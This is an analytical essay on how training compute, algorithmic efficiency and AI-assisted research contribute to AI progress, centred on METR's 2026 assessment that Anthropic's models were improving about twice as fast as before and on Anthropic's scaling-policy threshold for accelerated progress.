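Most accounts of AI progress treat training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate factors. By the usual figures, training compute grows about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grows about twelvefold.

If AI help doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, two years of gains would arrive in one. Efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, and with training compute growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow 36-fold. To match that without faster research, a developer would have to increase its training compute 12-fold a year (12 × 3 = 36). Chip makers could not supply that growth to the whole field, since the computing power of the AI chips they sell grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

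The comparison between revenue-funded compute and AI-accelerated research holds only if algorithms would improve just as quickly, and help just as much, without more compute. Otherwise a developer needs a growing supply of chips to get the full benefit of faster research.

### How fast compute and methods have grown

The compute figure is the more reliable of the two, although developers have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI attributes roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, whose length grew about 1.4-fold a year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends leading models will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, training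 compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

The threefold figure for methods comes from a 2024 paper on language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pretraining, not the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

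| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× (95% interval 1.5–64×) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method |
| MIRI | Models from 2023–2025, including later training | 16–60× |
| Ho's best guess | All training | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) |

The ranges are wide because researchers know the training compute of only a few models. A common method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, often by fitting a line to a handful of points. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

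MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers can catch up by *distillation*, training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. Distillation does little to help the leading developer build a more capable model, so catch-up figures overstate how much the best models gain from better methods.

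Tenfold growth also implies that the Epoch Capabilities Index should have risen faster than it has. Older estimates of three- to fourfold growth agree with one another, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another is based on the falling prices of open models rather than on training compute.

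### Methods that pay off at large scale

The 2024 paper implied that pretraining had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced these gains. They took a small modern *Transformer*, the design behind almost all current language models, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed after each change to predict text equally well.

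Most of the improvements each gave less than a twofold gain, and they overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an *LSTM*, the main design before Transformers arrived in 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76 times and left a factor of 290 unexplained.

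They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute: it was about eightfold at an easy level of text prediction and 29-fold at a harder one. By contrast, Transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 gained from extra compute at nearly the same rate. Extending the curves to the size of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 operations, gave this breakdown:

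| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other improvements in the reconstruction | 2.6× | No |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, methods may have improved 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did.

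Measured efficiency can rise without anyone inventing anything. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, with compute growing at the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year. Its models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, but they show no measured progress against an ordinary Transformer because they are always twice as efficient. The 63 percent figure implies that the advantage over the LSTM grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the apparent annual gain would therefore fall to 37 percent even if research continued unchanged.

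Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive that past algorithmic progress favoured large scale. Ho is more cautious because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, and the conclusion extrapolates from them to about 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain when the estimated difference in slope is varied by 25 percent either way, but a different slope at larger sizes would change the totals a great deal. They also ran no experiments on data and stopped at methods from 2023, before reasoning models.

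Better data may explain much of what remains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and machine-written text aimed at the skills they want models to have. Ho suggests that such changes might account for most software progress, but he isn't convinced that the numbers support this, and he thinks scale-dependent methods matter too. He also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. So progress since 2023 may depend less on larger training runs than earlier progress did.

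### How better methods could stall

The usual accounting multiplies methods by compute:

capability = A × T

Here *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues set against this an extreme case in which methods help only up to the scale of the training run:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of *A* and *T*. Suppose a developer starts with methods at 50 and compute at 100, in arbitrary units.

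| Methods (*A*) | Compute (*T*) | Capability, usual formula | Capability, scale-limited formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 160,000 | 160,000 |

The first doubling of methods doubles capability under both formulas. Under the scale-limited formula, a further fourfold improvement adds nothing until compute has grown to match, and then capability rises 16-fold. If that formula is right, AI researchers could develop many excellent methods and see no benefit until they had more chips.

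The real relationship is probably less abrupt than this. In Gundlach's experiments, Transformers beat LSTMs even at tiny scales, so methods that favour large scale can still help at small scale. But the formula shows why a smooth record can mislead. Both formulas fit the data equally well as long as compute grows fast enough to stay ahead of methods.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

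Compute also limits how quickly researchers find better methods. The size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between research labour and experiment compute, usually written σ. If σ is above one, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce chips. If it is below one, the supply of chips caps research effort, however much labour is added.

In the following illustration, labour and compute matter equally at first and the number of chips stays fixed.

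| σ | Research effort with 4× the labour | With 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 0.5 | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 2.0× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 2.3× | 35× |

Values from 0.5 to 2.58 give fairly similar results during partial automation, when uplift is perhaps fourfold, but the results differ enormously once AI can supply a hundred times the labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each of their 27 observations covered one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. If companies buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper, compute and labour must be fairly easy to substitute for each other.

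Their first version measures compute in raw operations and estimates σ at 2.58, which means researchers and chips can easily replace each other. Their second measures compute in near-frontier experiments, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute of a leading training run, and estimates σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

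The answers differ because raw compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Developers spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as the price of a given number of operations fell, which is what buyers do when they can substitute a cheaper input for a more expensive one. But leading training runs grew much faster than chip prices fell. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of these runs rose 3.5-fold a year, so the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size rose just as fast. Wages rose far more slowly. By this measure, developers spent a growing share of their budgets on the input whose price was rising fastest, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

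The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may well have changed over a decade in which training runs grew so much.

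Whitfill and Wu also had to use total headcount, because their source did not separate researchers from sales staff, and they imputed many of the wages. They trust the data behind the first version somewhat more. But if the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result.

A σ of exactly zero would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's recent acceleration, unless experiment compute also accelerated, as Tadepalli argues. σ could still be somewhat below one, which would allow a useful research loop during partial automation but not a self-sustaining one on a fixed number of chips.

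### What happens if compute growth slows

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive the rule that halving compute growth halves the growth of AI's time horizon. They start from two observations: time horizons have grown at a steady rate since 2019, and so has developers' compute. Two equations connect them, with growth measured in logarithms:

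growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experiment compute

The number γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from one percent more effective compute. The second equation is where a standard model of research settles after a while: λ measures how much more experiment compute speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the equations combine into one:

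growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in compute

Everything before the last term is constant, which gives the halving rule.

The result depends on leaving labour out of the second equation. In that equation, only experiment compute improves methods, so making researchers faster, with AI or otherwise, has no effect. Because this assumption rules out a self-sustaining research loop, the forecast can't be evidence that the loop is weak.

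An appendix extends the analysis to include human researchers. The simple rule still holds if hiring slows along with compute, which the paper describes as plausible because the same causes drive both. It fails if AI labour keeps growing while growth in chip supply slows. The next table shows how much labour matters, using Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, a research staff that triples every year, and no help from AI. All three versions start from the usual twelvefold growth.

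| Growth in compute per year | Effective compute if methods improve regardless | If methods need people and chips | If methods need only chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 12× | 12× | 12× |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 6.2× | 5.2× |
| 2× | 6× | 4.5× | 3.5× |
| None | 3× | 1.7× | 1× |

If compute grows 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales have been growing, the three versions' results differ by less than a factor of 1.5. The results differ widely only if compute growth nearly stops.

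The paper applies its rule to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years, because that milestone is further off and more of the progress toward it would happen at the slower pace. The paper calls the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI has since raised its spending plans.

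In the paper's test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, a single slope explains 91 percent of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95 percent after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The gains level off slightly in the largest models, and the paper does not present the test as decisive.

### Moving credit from methods to compute

If part of the measured gain in efficiency comes from scale, the usual accounting overstates the contribution of new methods. When compute grows fourfold in a year, an efficiency advantage proportional to compute to the power 0.35 raises measured efficiency by a factor of about 1.6. If total efficiency triples that year, new methods and better data account for only the remaining factor of 1.9.

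The table divides a twelvefold rise in effective compute accordingly, measured in doublings. The last row assumes that half of the growth in compute came from the revenue loop.

| | Methods independent of compute | Part of the efficiency gain due to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 56% | 75% |
| New methods and better data | 44% | 25% |
| Revenue loop's contribution | 28% | 38% |

A loop's contribution is the progress that would disappear without it. The extra benefit from using the Transformer at a larger scale in a given year therefore counts as the chips' contribution, even though researchers had to invent the Transformer. That benefit would disappear without the year's chips, but the Transformer already existed at the start of the year, so it did not depend on that year's AI help.

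The same correction lowers the estimated strength of the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency triples each year because research effort triples. If effort accounted for only a 1.9-fold gain each year, the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.56, and their loop strength from about 0.6 to a third. Ho argues more generally that existing estimates of the return to research attribute gains from larger training runs to people's efforts. His higher estimate of software progress raises the return again, but on balance he thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before. He still sees perhaps a 15 percent chance that methods will improve 100,000-fold in a single year after AI research is automated.

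These transfers of credit to compute apply to estimates like the threefold one, which spans the years when Transformers replaced LSTMs. A slope fitted to modern models, such as 6.5 index points per *e*-fold of compute, already counts the Transformer's advantage at scale as a gain from compute, so transferring more credit would count that advantage twice. How much newer methods depend on scale is largely unknown, although Ho cites one case where better reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) increased models' gains from additional compute.

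Methods that work best at scale also help the revenue loop. They make each additional chip worth more, which gives the developer a stronger reason to buy compute, and they give customers a better model for the money. AI that helps find such methods still contributes to progress, but much of the gain arrives only when the developer can pay for a larger training run.

### Whether scaling shaped the methods

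Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for Gundlach's results. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. They had little reason to look for designs that would get more from a fixed number of chips when they expected to have four times as many the following year. They also could not confirm that a design would work at a scale no one could yet afford.

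On this reading, the record shows only what researchers looked for, not what they could find. If compute stopped growing, or if AI researchers had to improve a model on fixed hardware, the search could shift to methods that work at the size available. Economists call such a shift *directed technical change*. University laboratories already do some of this because they can't afford large runs.

This answers one of Ho's doubts. He suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would already have found them. That inference is weaker if the best-equipped researchers were mostly working on something else. Ho also gives an example of considerable progress without more compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. The comparison implies that methods improved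 two- to fivefold a year at that scale. Some of the gain may have come from training data that larger models wrote or filtered, and that part would still have depended on someone training the larger models.

In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. This fits the idea that developers found such methods because they had the chips. It also means that a developer with fixed compute would have to stop looking for the kind of method that has helped most so far. AI researchers might find enough small-scale improvements to compensate, but developers have little reason to prioritize these while sales and investors keep funding more chips.

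## Evidence that AI has sped up progress at leading developers

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was causing most of the acceleration. Much less is known about other leading developers.

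### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's headcount, its staff's use of AI, and the compute used for each kind of training. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR never tried the unreleased models and didn't ask to.

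METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might not be conclusive, because METR says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

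### How much faster the models improved

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). After October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the newer trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies that the older trend was about 15 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
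| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models or its assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks. Those assumptions matter because a capability index has no natural unit. When a model already passes nearly every task in most tests, its score depends on a few hard ones, and an analyst who assumes larger gaps in difficulty between those tasks will find faster progress. Anthropic's benchmarks are approaching this point. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions, which produce speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, fit the data about equally well.

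METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from catching up, since a company that starts behind the leader can improve faster than the field for a while by adopting methods others have already found.

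Anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after. Recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. They also help explain how Anthropic could be accelerating while Epoch AI's best public score rose at a steady 15 points a year up to June 2026. METR's finding surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

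### A bigger model or a faster pace

Mythos Preview was such a large step that the estimated speed-up depends heavily on when the change in pace is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two calculations that Anthropic made in April 2026 using the same models. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, released in February, progress rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

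Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of model, larger than Opus. If so, Anthropic's later models might return to the old pace. Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, according to a guess in the essay, which would be roughly in line with the industry's long-term trend but might be above Anthropic's own. Anthropic later found that Mythos Preview was almost six points above the earlier trend, while Opus 4.7, which came out after it but scored lower, was only about one point above. One would expect this if size explained much of the jump.

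The main evidence against a one-time jump alone is that the unreleased models continued to improve quickly after Mythos, so METR thinks a lasting change in pace is more plausible. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but finds that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before matches METR's graph quite well. In that case, the lasting increase in pace is 63 percent instead of the 90 percent implied by METR's main estimate, or about 30 percent smaller.

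Anthropic may also train its models more heavily on the skills its internal benchmarks measure, which would inflate its internal scores relative to those from Epoch AI's independent tests. METR suggests the opposite, that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other models.

A doubled pace on AECI also doesn't mean Claude's usefulness is growing twice as fast. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks with easily checked answers and considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

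AI progress can accelerate without help from AI, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration driven by those models in three of four measures of capability.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other factors played a large part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because it saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training. Those figures aren't public, so readers can't check this themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, says Anthropic redacted the team's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

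One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

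Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, because researchers who try far more ideas need more chips to test them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the resulting split. If experiment compute grew in step with researchers' productivity, labour supplied 55 percent of the gain under Greenblatt's formula. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI, 36 percent to experiment compute and the remaining 20 percent to other causes.

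This is consistent with METR's statements, which rule out only faster growth in *training* compute. One researcher METR interviewed described being "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute.

Tadepalli's split assumes that each extra chip costs about as much as the last. If extra chips become more expensive, a sensible company buys fewer of them and AI's share of the acceleration rises. He calculates that AI's share returns to 80 percent only if the cost of more compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of the company's supply. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, far less than that. But the company also loses revenue when it takes chips away from customers, so the true cost of more experiments could have risen faster than rents did. AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic was slow to move chips to research. Tadepalli doubts this, because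 his model would require Anthropic to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

Anthropic could settle whether Tadepalli or Davidson is right about experiment compute by publishing how much it used in each quarter.

### Cotra's reading and whether it compounds

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, because researchers must work much faster for models to improve even modestly faster. On her assumptions, Anthropic's researchers probably now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up the company's research this much.

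Her estimate has some support from Anthropic's staff, who said in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But METR considers this very loose evidence. The figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji.

Cotra worries more that faster researchers will produce better models, which will make the researchers faster still. She says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose Anthropic's models now improve by 29 AECI points a year and the pace doubles with every 29 points gained. The next 29 points would take about nine months, the following 29 a little over four, and the 29 after that about two. If better models did not raise the pace any further, each 29-point gain would take a full year.

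METR's main estimate compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope afterwards, so it would be 1.9 whether the pace had doubled once and stayed there or had been climbing all year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

Even taken at face value, the staff polls do not show a self-sustaining research loop. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and a 12-fold uplift in October. At 29 points a year, the models gained about 17 points in those seven months, so the reported uplift grew by about 7 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that a self-sustaining loop would require research effort to grow by about 15 percent per point, and effort grows more slowly than uplift because it also depends on chips.

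Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has changed his mind less about whether progress would keep accelerating after that, and thinks it "could go either way". He thinks some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. That would suggest higher returns to research, but it would also mean that AI assistance explains less of the speed-up so far.

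### Surveys and the 2025 trial

METR's assessment is about how quickly a company's models improved, whereas most other evidence is about how people work, including what they report about themselves.

| When | Model | Reported uplift | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2×, mean over 3× | Heavy users at Anthropic |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Median 4× | 130 research staff |
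| October 2026 | Best internal model | Average 12× | Staff voting in Slack polls |

The figures rise sixfold in less than a year, but the questions differed. In March, Anthropic asked people how much more they produced than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Respondents to the October polls estimated how much faster they were at their own work, which may now consist largely of tasks AI does well. Anthropic expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research asked the company to publish the exact question and say how long people had spent answering it.

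An older trial also gives reason to doubt such answers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could do with AI. The programmers took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. A commenter on *wunan's Shortform* cites the trial as a reason to disbelieve the self-reports about Opus 4.5.

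The slowdown finding is now out of date. The programmers in the trial used early-2025 tools on large projects they already knew very well, before AI could reliably carry out long programming tasks alone. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data on how AI accelerates software developers. METR's later pilot experiment compared two Claude models with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI.

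The trial still gives reason to doubt self-reports, because participants misjudged the direction of the effect as well as its size. A survey can show that staff find AI more helpful than they did six months ago, but it is weak evidence that they are four times as productive, and even weaker evidence that the company's models are improving faster.

### Code, tasks and tests of judgement

Measuring code output doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own speed, but estimating uplift from it requires debatable assumptions. Kwa made such an estimate from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, but noted that others at METR disagreed with his conclusion and that only Claude had checked the mathematics.

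One reader of Kwa's note described how code output can multiply without research output doing the same. With AI, the reader's team tests more product ideas in code at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before. Another reader pointed out that code output could at most double if coding once took half of people's time, the other half was a strict bottleneck, and nobody wrote unneeded code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work or that much of it has little value, and we can't tell which from the amount of code alone.

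Anthropic's research automation index covers more than code. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a six-level scale, from none to doing the work entirely alone.

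In August, Claude led about 26 percent of the measured work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. It did none of the work entirely alone. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

This index measures AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26 percent that Claude led had taken no human time, and nothing else had changed, the whole job would have gone only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Collaboration on the other tasks could have added much more than that, or very little. Another objection, published on Redwood Research's blog, is that such shares don't reflect how AI changes what a company chooses to work on. A team that uses AI to fix hundreds of minor faults will raise AI's share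 of its work without getting the next model finished any sooner. In April 2026, for example, Claude fixed more than 800 causes of error in Anthropic's software. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it without AI.

Choosing what to do next is closer to the part of research that people still control. Anthropic tested Claude against its own researchers on this skill, and Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent with Opus 4.5 to 64 percent with Mythos Preview. Another Claude model judged the results and could see how each session had ended.

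With only 129 cases, each percentage is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The scores suggest that newer models have better judgement than older ones. But Mythos Preview's 64 percent doesn't mean that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had made a mistake. On the most open-ended programming problems, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months.

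Claude judged Claude's performance in the automation index, the next-step test and the success rates. If it judges answers like its own too generously, all three results are too high. The upward trends are more reliable than the levels, provided Anthropic used the same judge throughout.

These indicators have all risen together, which makes it hard to believe that AI gives researchers no real help. But none of them measures how much that help improves the next model. To estimate that, METR had to start from the models' scores and then weigh the possible causes.

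### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has committed to watching for this kind of change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

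Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the speedup had already passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

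METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on the rules and METR's assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

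The evidence is not precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from two. The multiple may also be too high, because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration from one to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how strictly Anthropic reads "plausibly attributable".

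METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. It agreed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the report. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months after publishing that criticism, METR was estimating an acceleration of this kind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

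### What METR's finding means for the revenue loop

If, as METR found, training compute grew no faster than before, its growth can't explain why progress sped up, though it can still explain a large part of the progress.

Fourfold annual growth in training compute adds about 9 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rough calculation could assume that it adds as much to AECI, that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, and that the rest came from causes such as hiring.

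| Source of growth, in AECI points a year | Before October 2025 | October 2026, on METR's 80% | October 2026, on Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Faster growth in experiment compute | – | – | 5 |
| AI help for researchers | – | 11 | 6 |
| Everything else | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 29 | 29 |

Training compute supplies nearly a third of the progress in this example, although it contributes nothing to the acceleration. With METR's figure, AI help adds slightly more than growth in training compute. With Tadepalli's, training and experiment compute together add more than twice as much as AI help. The table's compute figures still exclude the growth in experiment compute that would have happened at the old rate anyway, which is part of "everything else".

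Investors might have paid for some of the chips even if Claude had sold badly, so these contributions from compute are not the same as the revenue loop's contribution. METR's assessment does not cover Anthropic's finances. But even a constant 9 points a year requires a fourfold increase in training compute every year. If sales had stopped growing, investors would have had to pay for the next increase or Anthropic would have had to do without it.

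Revenue may also explain why METR saw no major bottleneck in experiment compute over the following 12 months. Tadepalli agrees with METR on this, because Anthropic can give research more compute. But it can do so only while someone pays for the chips, so a strong research loop makes the company more dependent on its sales.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its chips between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's published breakdown of its research compute covers only one week in July 2026, so it can't show whether experiment compute began to grow faster when progress did.
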